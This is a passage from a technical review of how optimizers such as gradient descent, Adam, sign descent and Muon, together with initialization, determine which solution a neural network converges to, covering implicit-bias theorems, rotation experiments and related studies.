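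Sign descent replaces (0.37, 0.12) with (1, 1), so the same neuron stays on the diagonal. However weak the vertical push is, sign descent makes it as large as the horizontal one. Neurons with output weight +1 that start above the axis therefore end up along (1, 1), and those that start below it end up along (1, −1). For neurons with output weight −1, the vertical push points back towards the axis, so they alternate between stepping up and down and end up pointing left. The resulting boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, a wedge similar to the best one. On the example data, it misclassifies about 15% of new points, compared with about 17% for the straight line.

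Under gradient flow, then, initialization does not affect any neuron's final direction, but under sign descent it still determines which way each neuron with output weight +1 turns. In a wide network, about half of these neurons start on each side, so different seeds produce nearly the same boundary. The seed matters more in a narrow network. With four such neurons, one seed in eight puts them all on the same side, and none then responds strongly to the other positive cluster.

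The theorems hold only under narrow conditions. The sign-descent theorem assumes tiny starting weights and an upper cluster between 0.8 and 1.5 standard deviations above the axis. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the wedge makes fewer errors than the straight line, but for round clusters that theorem requires a height of at least 1.6. No dataset of round clusters meets the conditions of both theorems, although the example shows the same ordering at a height of 1. The clusters also overlap, so no solution has zero loss. To test the simplifications, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 neurons on 5,000 points with the logistic loss, using Adam with momentum. The boundaries had the same shapes as in the theorems, and Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

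They analyzed momentum only for clusters shrunk to single points, where initialization also affects gradient descent. If only the upper positive point activates a neuron at initialization, only that point moves the neuron, which stays aligned with it. With the centres given above, about 30% of the neurons with output weight +1 end up aligned with a single positive point under gradient descent. Under sign descent, or Adam with very long running averages, about 59% keep a vertical component. All three decision boundaries bend, and gradient descent's bends least. Initialization doesn't affect the solution gradient flow reaches on the spread-out clusters, because every cluster contains points that activate each neuron.

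### Very wide networks

In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output, so training can fit the data while hardly moving any single weight. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The network then behaves like a linear model:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·(w − w₀)

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, w₀ is its starting weights, and φ(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights, evaluated at w₀. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart, 2020) uses this approximation to calculate the solution that training reaches under the squared loss.

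As in any linear model, gradient descent finds the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point. For a wide ReLU network, this solution is the sum of two functions. The first is the simplest fit to the training targets, which is almost the same for every random seed. The second is the network's initial function f₀ minus the simplest fit to f₀'s values on the training inputs. The second function is zero on the training inputs, so it doesn't affect the training loss, but it adds error on new inputs.

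In a network with L layers whose biases (the constant terms in each layer) start at zero, the size of the leftover is proportional to σᴸ, where σ is the initialization scale. Halving σ divides the leftover by four in a two-layer network and by eight in a three-layer one. The squared test error it causes falls by factors of 16 and 64. Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained networks with thousands of neurons per layer on 100 images of the digits 0 and 1, and the test error grew with σ at the predicted rate when σ was large. They recommend retraining from the same random draw with a gradually smaller σ for as long as the error on held-out data keeps falling. A very small σ makes training impractically slow.

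Shrinking the initialization does not remove the effect of the optimizer. AdaGrad's rescaling of the gradient changes which fit counts as the simplest. When all gradients lie along one line, as with a single training example, and the initialization is small, the final network is approximately

f(x) = φ(x)·Dφ(x₁) · y₁ / (φ(x₁)·Dφ(x₁))

where (x₁, y₁) is the training example and D multiplies each entry by AdaGrad's rescaling factor. Setting D to 1 gives gradient descent's solution. For the linear model in the previous section, with input (1, 2) and target 1, φ(x) is just x and D multiplies the two entries by 1 and ½. The formula then gives the weights (⅓, ⅓), where sign descent and Adam also end from zero. With more training examples, AdaGrad's factors can change during the run, and the solution then also depends on the path.

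Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved that, in the lazy regime with a small learning rate, SGD learns almost the same function as full-batch gradient descent, so batch size barely matters. Batch size does affect the solution for adaptive methods whose scaling factors change during training. In the paper's experiments, AdaGrad and Adam had higher test error than gradient descent, although all the networks fit the training data equally well.

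The lazy regime leaves out an important part of ordinary training, the learning of new features. The features φ(x) stay fixed at those of the random starting network, and training only changes how the network combines them. In the three-cluster network, by contrast, the neurons turn to new directions.

### Margins in deeper networks

The margin theorems for linear classifiers extend to some networks whose weights move far from their initial values. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number z multiplies its output by zᴸ, where L is usually the number of layers. Networks without biases are homogeneous if they have no activation function or use ReLU. As with linear classifiers on separable data, the logistic loss keeps the weights growing, so the theorems describe the direction they approach.

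Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, answered this for full-batch training in continuous time. If the direction of the weights settles down and the margin stays positive, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. The optimizer determines how that margin measures the size of the weights:

| Optimizer | Measure of the weights' size |
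|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Euclidean length |
| Sign descent with momentum, and Adam without a stability constant | Largest absolute entry |
| Muon with exact singular values | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |
| Muon for matrices, Adam for other weights | The larger of the Muon and Adam measures, weighted by the ratio of their learning rates |

The proof requires the learning rate to shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the number of layers, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. The threshold is 1/√t for two layers and t^(−2/3) for three. With such a schedule, Adam's steps approach those of sign descent, for the same reason as in linear models. The proof also requires a smooth network, such as one that squares the output of each ReLU. In experiments on handwritten digits, each optimizer reached the largest margin by its own measure, with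 both ordinary and squared ReLU.

These theorems are weaker than the ones for linear models. A linear classifier has a single direction that maximizes the Euclidean margin, but a network can have several directions that satisfy the first-order conditions, and the initialization can determine which one training reaches. An example is the model u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂, which is homogeneous with L = 3, trained on the input (1, 1) with the label +1. Under gradient flow, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so the larger weight grows faster. From (1.1, 1) the direction approaches (1, 0), and from (1, 1.1) it approaches (0, 1). The two solutions have equal Euclidean margins but give opposite labels to the new input (1, −1). Sign descent raises both weights equally, so the direction approaches (1, 1) from any positive initialization. In this model the final direction depends on initialization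 under gradient descent but not under sign descent, the reverse of what happens on the three clusters.

The learning-rate schedule can also make the solution depend on the start of training again. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi studied Adam with learning rates proportional to t^α. In a network with L layers, the relative sizes of Adam's divisors freeze when α is above 1/L − ½, as they can in a linear model when the learning rate grows fast enough. For three or more layers, this range includes a constant learning rate. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight, and its limit satisfies the conditions for a margin that depends on the early history of the run.

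A proof for linear networks with one neuron per hidden layer shows that no single measure of size describes all of Adam's limits under such schedules. On a fixed dataset of two examples, changing only the starting weights can steer the final direction to any point in a region. When α is between the two thresholds, 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, Adam still favours the largest-entry margin if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries.

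In three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 digit images, learning rates that shrank faster led to a larger largest-entry margin. This ordering remained after the usual stability constant of 10⁻⁸ was restored. Two Adam runs with different learning-rate schedules can therefore have different biases, which matters when comparing Adam with other optimizers.

### Components learned in sequence or together

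A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together with no activation function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The function it has to learn splits into separate components, and the strength s of each component is a singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets.

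Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared how gradient flow and a simplified Muon learn these components from small starting weights. Their version has exact singular values and no momentum, and they credit its analysis on deep linear networks to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. For a component of strength s in a two-layer network, suppose both layers have the same weight u, so that the learned strength is u². The two rules are then:

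gradient flow: rate of change of u = u(s − u²)

simplified Muon: rate of change of u = 1, until u² = s

Under gradient flow, a tiny u grows exponentially at rate s, so strong components are learned long before weak ones. With strengths 4 and 1 and a start of u = 0.01, the strong component is half learned at time 1.3 and the weak one at time 4.6. Between these times, the loss stays almost flat for a while because the network is near a saddle point, where it has learned the strong component and the gradient for the weak one is tiny. Simplified Muon evens out the singular values of the gradient, so both components grow at the same speed. The weak one is fully learned at time 1 and the strong one at time 2, with no plateau in the loss.

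Gradient descent learns components one at a time, which is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions first. Simplified Muon removes both this bias and the pauses. If the data determine a single linear function, both methods still reach it and differ only in the order in which they learn its components. That order can affect the solution when training stops early or when many solutions fit the data. When many solutions fit, gradient descent may fit all the data with a few components before the others have grown. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for such effects in experiments, which are covered with the comparisons of trained networks.

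They proved a similar result for a simplified linear form of attention with as many heads as input dimensions. Gradient flow learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns all heads together. This proof, like the two-rate comparison above, assumes that the starting weights are already aligned with the principal directions of the data. It therefore shows what Muon's geometry does after alignment, but little about what happens when the starting weights point in arbitrary directions.

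Reducing the initial u from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the time gradient flow needs to learn the weak component, but lengthens simplified Muon's run by only about 0.01. The final function is the same in each case.

### Noise from small batches

The theorems so far have mostly concerned full batches. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied whether a network's first layer ignores inputs outside the support, which is the set of inputs relevant to the target. In the terms of the first section, this is a question about weights, because a network can ignore an input by zeroing weights in any layer.

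One irrelevant input is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the model predicts pqx, where p is the first-layer weight and q the second-layer weight, and the targets are pure noise, unrelated to x. The best prediction is zero, which the model makes if either weight is zero. If g is the average of (error × x) over the batch, one step of training is:

p ← p − ηqg, q ← q − ηpg

Each gradient descent step multiplies p² − q² by exactly 1 − η²g². With full batches, g goes to zero as the product pq approaches its best value. If the learning rate is small, p² − q² hardly changes, so the starting weights determine which weight stays nonzero. Starting from (0.5, 0.2), gradient descent ends near (0.46, 0), so the first layer still passes on the irrelevant input. Starting from (0.2, 0.5), it ends near (0, 0.46).

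With small batches, noise keeps g fluctuating. Every fluctuation shrinks p² − q², while the loss keeps the product pq near zero, so both weights decay to zero from any start. The number of steps this takes is roughly proportional to b/η², where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and y·x has a typical size of 1, shrinking p² − q² by a factor of about 2.7 takes 100,000 steps with batches of 10 and a million steps with batches of 100.

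Beneventano and colleagues proved a version of this for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. Mini-batch SGD removes the irrelevant inputs in the first layer with high probability, whatever the random initialization. Full-batch gradient descent does so with probability below 1/Lᵏ for L layers and k irrelevant inputs. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand. For linear networks with full weight matrices, they proved that SGD shrinks the irrelevant first-layer weights faster than full-batch training does, but they did not prove that these weights reach zero.

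The result requires noisy labels or a target that the model cannot represent. If the model can fit every example exactly, the fluctuations die out and the effect disappears. Weights attached to inputs that are always zero, such as the corner pixels of the digit images, keep their initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. With ReLU neurons, some irrelevant weights can even grow. Beneventano and colleagues found in experiments on nonlinear networks that smaller batches reduced the dependence on initialization, but they have no general proof for that case.

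This also explains why batch size matters here and not in the lazy regime. Very wide networks fit every example, which removes the gradient noise, and their weights hardly move. In the noisy linear network, SGD keeps moving between solutions with nearly the same loss after the loss stops improving.

### When the start matters

The starting weights affect the solution when training doesn't move them in some directions. In the lazy regime, gradients don't change the part of the starting function that the training inputs don't constrain. In the two-weight model with an irrelevant input, full-batch training stops once the product of the weights is zero, whichever weight is zero. Gradient noise or weight decay can remove the dependence on the starting weights by moving the weights after the fit is good. Logistic loss also keeps the weights moving, but in a nonlinear network this doesn't always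 remove the dependence, because the starting weights may already have determined which of several solutions the growing weights approach.

The update rule has a more consistent effect, since it determines which solutions are candidates. Sign descent cannot reach the straight boundary on the three clusters from an ordinary random start, and gradient flow cannot reach the bent boundary from any start. In the lazy regime, AdaGrad converges to a different solution from gradient descent even with an infinitely small initialization. Initialization then determines which of an optimizer's candidates the network converges to, and how much it can change the solution depends on the problem. "Optimizer" here includes the settings, because Adam's candidates change with its learning-rate schedule and SGD's with its batch size.

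Most of these theorems describe the direction of the weights or the function the network computes, not whether two optimizers' solutions lie in the same linearly connected basin. Other work studies that question, including an analysis of two-layer networks whose AdamW and Muon solutions are disconnected. The proofs also rely on features that large models lack, such as linear activations, aligned starting weights or widths far beyond the number of training examples, so experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are in practice.

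## Experiments that rotate the parameters before training

An SGD run and an Adam run usually differ in learning rate and training speed as well as in update rule. Rotation experiments avoid these extra differences by comparing an optimizer with itself. Researchers make two copies of a network that have different weights but compute the same function, then train both in the same way. If the copies' outputs come to differ by more than rounding errors can explain, the update rule is responsible.

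### Why rotated copies can stay together

Many models contain a product of two weight matrices, W = UVᵀ, and their loss depends only on that product. Multiplying both factors by a rotation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity, leaves the product unchanged:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

The gradients rotate too. If the gradient for U is G in the original copy, it is GQ in the rotated copy, so a step of gradient descent takes the rotated copy to

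UQ − ηGQ = (U − ηG)Q

After a gradient descent step, the rotated copy's U equals the original copy's new U rotated by the same Q. The same holds for V and for every later step, so the two copies always compute the same function. Gradient descent is therefore rotation-equivariant, meaning that its whole run rotates along with the starting weights. Because both copies start with the same function and use the same data, batches and learning rate, under any optimizer a gap larger than the noise floor must come from how the update rule treats individual coordinates.

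A model with four weights shows how Adam creates such a gap. The model computes W = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and starts with u = (0, 0) and v = (3, 4). Rotating both vectors gives a second copy with u = (0, 0) and v = (5, 0), and both copies start at W = 0. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit that W rises. The negative gradient for u is then v. The gradient for v is proportional to u, which is zero, so v doesn't move on the first step.

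| Optimizer | Original copy: change in u, new W | Rotated copy: change in u, new W |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η(3, 4), W = 25η | η(5, 0), W = 25η |
| Muon without momentum | η(0.6, 0.8), W = 5η | η(1, 0), W = 5η |
| Adam | η(1, 1), W = 7η | η(1, 0), W = 5η |

After one step, Adam's two copies compute different functions because Adam squares each entry of the gradient. Squaring the entries of (3, 4) gives (9, 16), and rotating that result gives (18.2, 2.4). Rotating first and then squaring gives (25, 0), so Adam's divisors don't rotate along with the weights. Swapping weights or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem, because the squares stay the same apart from their order.

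Singh tested this contrast on twelve random versions of the table-recovery task from the first section. Each version was trained from an original start, four randomly rotated copies of it, and a copy with swapped columns and flipped signs. Both kinds of change moved the starting weights by about 1.4 times their own length. Swaps and flips left Adam's final table unchanged up to rounding error, but the random rotations changed it by 33% of its size on average. Gradient descent's final table did not change in either case. Randomly perturbing the starting weights by one part in ten million changed Adam's table by less than a millionth of its size, so instability cannot explain the 33%.

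### Nine optimizers on one task

The norm alone often determines whether an optimizer is rotation-equivariant. Singh proved that steepest descent under a norm is rotation-equivariant if rotating the rows of a matrix never changes the norm. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) keeps its Euclidean length and its singular value at 5 but changes its largest entry from 4 to 5. The norms behind gradient descent and Muon therefore meet the condition, but the largest-entry norm does not. Singh also proved that a rule using only the current gradient G is rotation-equivariant exactly when its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. Rotation replaces G with GQ, which leaves GGᵀ unchanged because GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ.

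Singh then used nine optimizers to fit the 40-by-40 table. The target has rank 3, so three singular values and their directions describe it completely. U and V were also 40 by 40, which leaves room for solutions of much higher rank, and their entries started at random values of about 0.001. Each run continued until the loss fell below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error is the distance between the learned and true tables, divided by the size of the true table, so an all-zero answer has an error of 1. Effective rank measures how many singular values contribute substantially to the learned table.

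The nine optimizers include Scalar-Adam, which divides every weight's update by the same number, the typical gradient size across both factors. Signum is sign descent with momentum, and Lion is similar. Adafactor saves memory by storing only row and column averages of the squared gradients.

| Optimizer | Rotation-equivariant | Mean recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
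| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

The means are over three seeds. The worst run of a rotation-equivariant optimizer had an error of 0.313, and the best run from the other group had 0.337, so the two groups did not overlap, but the gap was small.

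For each optimizer, Singh reported the learning rate with the lowest recovery error, which can only be identified by knowing the true table. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across learning rates that differed by a factor of 100. The choice mattered a great deal for Muon, whose error was 0.91 at the rate that fitted the measurements in the fewest steps. This was the only one of the nine results in the wrong group.

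With ten seeds and tables of up to 256 by 256, gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon still had lower mean errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. But gradient descent's advantage over Adam shrank between sizes 64 and 256, as its error rose from 0.143 to 0.410 and Adam's rose from 0.574 to 0.741.

### Uneven step sizes

Adam and scalar-Adam differ only in their divisors. Singh built a dial between them by using

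divisor = (√v)ᵖ × s¹⁻ᵖ

where v is a weight's own running average of squared gradients and s is the square root of the average of v over all weights. Setting p to 1 gives Adam, and setting it to 0 gives scalar-Adam. Momentum and everything else stay the same. As p went from 1 to 0 in five settings, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201, with the best learning rate at each setting. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001 it fell from 0.576 to 0.201. The dial had almost no effect at the largest rate, 0.1, where every setting had an error of about 0.6.

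Turning the dial makes the step sizes uniform and also restores rotation equivariance. To separate these effects, Singh tried a rule with one divisor for each row of U and V. Rotation mixes the entries within a row but leaves the row's length unchanged, so this rule is rotation-equivariant even though different rows get different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, which closes about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30% to the broken rotation symmetry and the rest to uneven step sizes.

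The 30% is probably an overestimate of what the symmetry itself contributes, because sharing a divisor across a row also evens out the step sizes within that row. In the twelve-problem experiment, rotating Adam's start changed the final table a great deal but its recovery error by only 0.008 on average, which was within the noise. Random Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation, so no choice of coordinates can be better for Adam on average. The coordinates affect which wrong table Adam reaches, but most of the error seems to come from the uneven step sizes.

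Uniform steps also have a cost. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

### How fast small singular values grow

Three results don't fit a simple division into optimizers that respect rotation and optimizers that don't:

- Signum recovered the table almost perfectly when Singh lowered the learning rate more gradually. Starting from a rate of 0.003, its error fell from 0.445 with 20,000 steps to 0.054 with 40,000 and 0.000 with 60,000. Starting from 0.001, it stayed between 0.65 and 0.72.
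- Shampoo adds a constant, called damping, to its matrices to keep them stable. With that constant fixed, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five larger table sizes.
- Singh designed a rotation-equivariant rule that multiplies the gradient of each factor by an inverse matrix computed from the other factor. Its error was 0.61, worse than Adam's 0.573.

Rotation equivariance therefore doesn't guarantee a good solution, and an optimizer without it can sometimes find one. Singh's explanation also depends on how fast a rule grows small singular values compared with large ones. Many rotation-equivariant rules keep the singular directions of the gradient and replace each singular value σ with h(σ). Gradient descent uses h(σ) = ησ, so from a small initialization it learns strong components long before weak ones, as it does in deep linear networks. Muon uses h(σ) = η, so every component gets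 an update of the same size. Singh's own rule also boosts weak directions, and its solutions had an effective rank of 13.7.

To see when each schedule helps, Singh added a "tail" of many weak components to the target, outside the three main ones. The table gives mean recovery errors over ten seeds, with the tail's share measured as a fraction of the target's summed squared entries.

| Tail's share of the target | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
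|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.191 | 0.555 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.597 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

Muon was better than gradient descent when the target was close to rank 3, and worse once the tail exceeded about 4%. Both are rotation-equivariant, so a rotation test cannot distinguish them. (Signum's near-perfect recovery also depended on a target of exactly rank 3. A tail of 1% raised its error to 0.29.)

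The schedule h is only a partial explanation. On the first step, without damping, Shampoo and exact Muon have the same h, but over a whole run Shampoo's error was 0.286 and Muon's was 0.000. Shampoo accumulates gradients from all past steps and Muon works on momentum, so a one-step formula doesn't fully describe either of them. Singh leaves open how to predict the rank of the final solution from the schedule.

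### Images, attention heads and adapters

The recovery task is artificial, so Singh also used four hyperspectral images. Each image is a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength. The model trains on a random subset of the entries and predicts the others with a product of two factors of rank 48. Singh compared the optimizers at the same training loss, so that a slower one would not look different only because it had fitted the data less.

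Two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates produced matrices that differed by 0.002% to 0.023%, which served as the noise floor. As Singh lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.000001, scalar-Adam's distance from gradient descent shrank to 0.003% to 0.06%, while Adam's levelled off between about 5% and 18%, which is 2.7 to 3.8 orders of magnitude above the floor. Lowering the learning rate another tenfold changed little on the two images where Singh tried it, so large steps don't explain Adam's gap.

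Neither optimizer was consistently more accurate on these images. With each at its best learning rate, the difference in error on unseen entries ranged from about 11% in Adam's favour to about 8% in gradient descent's favour, depending on the image and on how many entries the model was trained on.

Transformers have the same symmetry. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and rotating both matrices together leaves every score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The models in one pair differed by a rotation of each head. Those in another differed by a perturbation of one part in ten million, to measure the noise floor, and those in a third were identical, to check the code.

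After one step, the outputs of Adam's rotated twins differed by 0.4%, about 12,000 times the difference between the perturbed twins. By the end of training, the rotated twins' query-key products differed by 56%, although their accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. The rotated twins trained with SGD and scalar-Adam stayed at the noise floor. Muon's rotated twins also ended far apart, but its perturbed twins did too, so the growth of rounding errors caused the difference, not the rotation.

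Larger networks, including one trained on text, also split at the first step under Adam. Singh then rotated one of the text-trained twins to match the other as closely as possible and averaged their weights. Averaging raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models), compared with 1.72 for two networks with unrelated random starts. When the network was trained for 100 steps before being copied and rotated, the increase fell to about 0.003 nats.

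The same symmetry exists in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by freezing its weights and training a small product BA that is added to them. B starts at zero, like u in the four-weight example, so rotated twins begin with identical adapters. Under Adam, the adapters were 79% apart after one step. At the end of training, they were 97% apart on modular addition and 28% apart on text. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins differed only by rounding error.

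### Preferred coordinates in transformers

Before these experiments, researchers had seen signs that Adam might visibly affect trained networks. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. Rotating this vector and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match doesn't change the network's function, so no coordinate should be special. But large language models often have a few coordinates with values many times larger than the rest.

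In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some coordinates of the residual stream are special. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If no coordinate is special, the entries of the residual stream should have a kurtosis of about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, but after a random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3.

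Replacing the normalization layers with a version that treats all coordinates alike did not remove the extreme values, so the original layers were not the cause. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished network's matrices barely changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues also trained two networks with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation at every layer, so the rotations cancelled and the layers still shared coordinates, in which the extreme values remained. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, so the layers shared no coordinates, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Both networks reached the same loss as the original. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was responsible, because it was the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates separately.

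Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories using either Adam or SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The optimizer could therefore be identified from the trained network, as the update-geometry explanation predicts. The experiment used only one small model, but its results agree with those of Elhage and colleagues on a model over ten times larger.

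### Adam in rotated coordinates

Elhage and colleagues found that their rotations did not make training worse, but broader rotations do. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) left each network's weights unrotated. At each step they rotated the gradient, used Adam to compute an update from it, and rotated the update back. This procedure would not change how SGD behaves.

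Random rotations of all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and by 96% for a vision transformer with 22 million. They hardly affected the training of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Mixing only the weights that feed into the same neuron did no harm, while mixing the weights of a whole layer did some harm and mixing those of all layers did more. This may be why Elhage and colleagues saw no slowdown, since each of their rotations mixed weights only within rows or columns of a single matrix.

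Rotating each gradient matrix towards its own singular directions, and updating those directions every 250 steps, helped Adam train GPT-2 better than it did in the model's normal coordinates. The gradient is nearly diagonal in the rotated coordinates, so Adam's entry-by-entry division evens out the gradient's singular values, much as Muon does. Across the rotations tested, Adam reached a lower loss when the singular values of its updates were more even. However, these experiments measured how well Adam trains and did not compare the final solutions.

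*PolarAdamW* (Zhang, 2026) separates two properties of Muon, its even singular values and its rotation equivariance. The paper's hybrid optimizer rescales the gradient as Adam does and then evens out the singular values as Muon does, which removes the rotation equivariance. On a small vision transformer, the hybrid averaged 73.5% test accuracy, against 71.5% for Muon and 64.0% for AdamW. On networks for 3D point clouds, whose architecture makes some choices of coordinates arbitrary, Muon beat the hybrid at all four network sizes. On an ordinary transformer, an optimizer can therefore benefit from depending on the coordinates, perhaps because they carry information that Adam's rescaling uses.

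Making an optimizer respect symmetries can also change the solution it finds. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, built a version of Adam that respects attention-head rotations and three other symmetries. On a language model trained well past the point where it fitted its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this optimizer and 5.88 with AdamW. Because the optimizer handles all four symmetries at once, this result does not show how much of the improvement comes from rotation.

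### Rotated data and Adam's richer features

In the three-cluster problem that Vasudeva and colleagues studied, sign descent and Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. But the clusters were aligned with the coordinate axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied what happens when the data are rotated. This is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights, because W(Qx) = (WQ)x.

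Tilting the data counterclockwise by 5.6 degrees was enough to remove the bend in the boundary. In the experiments, the positive clusters had centres at about (2.66, 1.15) and (2.66, −1.15), and the negative one at about (−2.90, 0). Consider a neuron with output weight +1 that points straight down. Before the tilt, the data push it about 12 times as strongly to the right as down, but sign descent still turns it towards the lower diagonal, as in the earlier example. The tilt adds an upward push about a tenth the size of the rightward one, which slightly exceeds the downward push. Sign descent then moves the neuron up and to the right, and every neuron of its kind ends up along (1, 1). The boundary becomes the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

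Sign descent's line stays in the same place over a range of tilts because sign descent uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Gradient descent's line turns with the data and makes fewer errors at almost every angle. DePavia and colleagues proved that for any tilt that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, there are clusters for which this happens, though smaller tilts require more extreme clusters. In their experiments, Adam behaved like sign descent, even when the output weights and biases were also trained.

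They also estimated the directions in which gradients vary most, averaged over random weights, and ran Adam in those coordinates. Because these coordinates turn with the data, Adam recovers its bent boundary at any angle. This also required raising Adam's stability constant from 10⁻⁸ to 3, but raising the constant without changing the coordinates produced nearly straight boundaries. Adam's preference for richer features thus depends on both its settings and the coordinates of the data.

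### Where the starting weights still matter

A rotation test holds the starting function fixed, so it can show that update geometry affects the solution but cannot rule out an effect of initialization. Singh's own experiments contain evidence of such an effect. Making the starting weights of the recovery task ten times larger raised the error from 0.131 to 0.318 for gradient descent and from 0.201 to 0.358 for scalar-Adam. The error barely changed for Adam (0.573 to 0.584) and stayed at 0.000 for Muon.

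The difference comes from how small singular values grow. Under gradient descent, a smaller initialization leaves the weak components further behind when the strong ones finish growing. If one component is four times as strong as another, making the initial product W ten times smaller makes the weak one about 5.6 times smaller when the strong one finishes. Under Muon, the weak component has always finished growing by then. Update geometry therefore determines how strongly the initialization scale affects the solution.

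The LoRA experiments allow a rough comparison, under Adam, between rotating the initialization and drawing a new random one. Rotating it moved the final adapter by 97% on modular addition and 28% on text, while drawing a new one moved it by about 140% and 130%, respectively. The new initialization had the larger effect on both tasks, by a factor of almost five on text.

Rotation is one way to change a network's weights without changing its function. Another that often works is to multiply one weight matrix by c and divide the next by c. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that AdamW runs started from the original and rescaled weights don't stay equivalent. Adam gives both copies the same step, but to stay equivalent, the enlarged weights would have to move c times as far and the shrunken ones 1/c times as far. For example, the we, pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product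 of 1. If Adam raises every weight by 0.01, the first product becomes 1.02 and the second becomes 1.10.

Gradient descent fails this test as well. If the loss falls by 1 for each unit that the product of the two parameters rises, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the product from 1 to 1.02 when the parameters start at (1, 1), and from 1 to 2.00 when they start at (10, 0.1). So even an optimizer that passes every rotation test can reach different solutions from two starting points that compute the same function.

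## Experiments that vary initialization and optimizer separately

Rotation experiments change the starting weights but not the starting function. To compare the effects of initialization and optimizer directly, researchers can use a crossed design, training a network with every combination of several initializations and several optimizers while keeping everything else fixed. In a table of the results with one row per initialization and one column per optimizer, differences along a row show the effect of the optimizer from that initialization, and differences down a column show the effect of initialization under that optimizer.

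In the linear model with one data point, changing the initialization had a larger effect under sign descent than under gradient descent. A study that varies the initialization under only one optimizer, and then the optimizer from only one initialization, cannot detect this kind of statistical interaction.

### Early comparisons

Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained three image networks with five standard optimizers and some variants of their own. All runs of a network began from the same weights and used the same batches. The final accuracies were similar, but the final weights lay in separate low-loss regions. To check whether the trained networks were rearranged copies of one another, they compared the networks' predictions on held-out images. For VGG, a convolutional network, any two optimizers gave different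 labels to about 8% of the images. Each network was wrong on about 11%, so two of them could disagree on at most about 22%.

Im and colleagues then repeated the runs from different starting weights. The loss around the final weights had nearly the same shape in every run of one optimizer, and a different shape for other optimizers. They traced this to the size of the weights, which was characteristic of each optimizer. The update-geometry explanation predicts this kind of pattern. However, runs from different starting weights varied much more without batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. The 8% figure also has no baseline for run-to-run variation, because they compared the repeated runs by accuracy and the shape of the loss, not by how often their labels differed.

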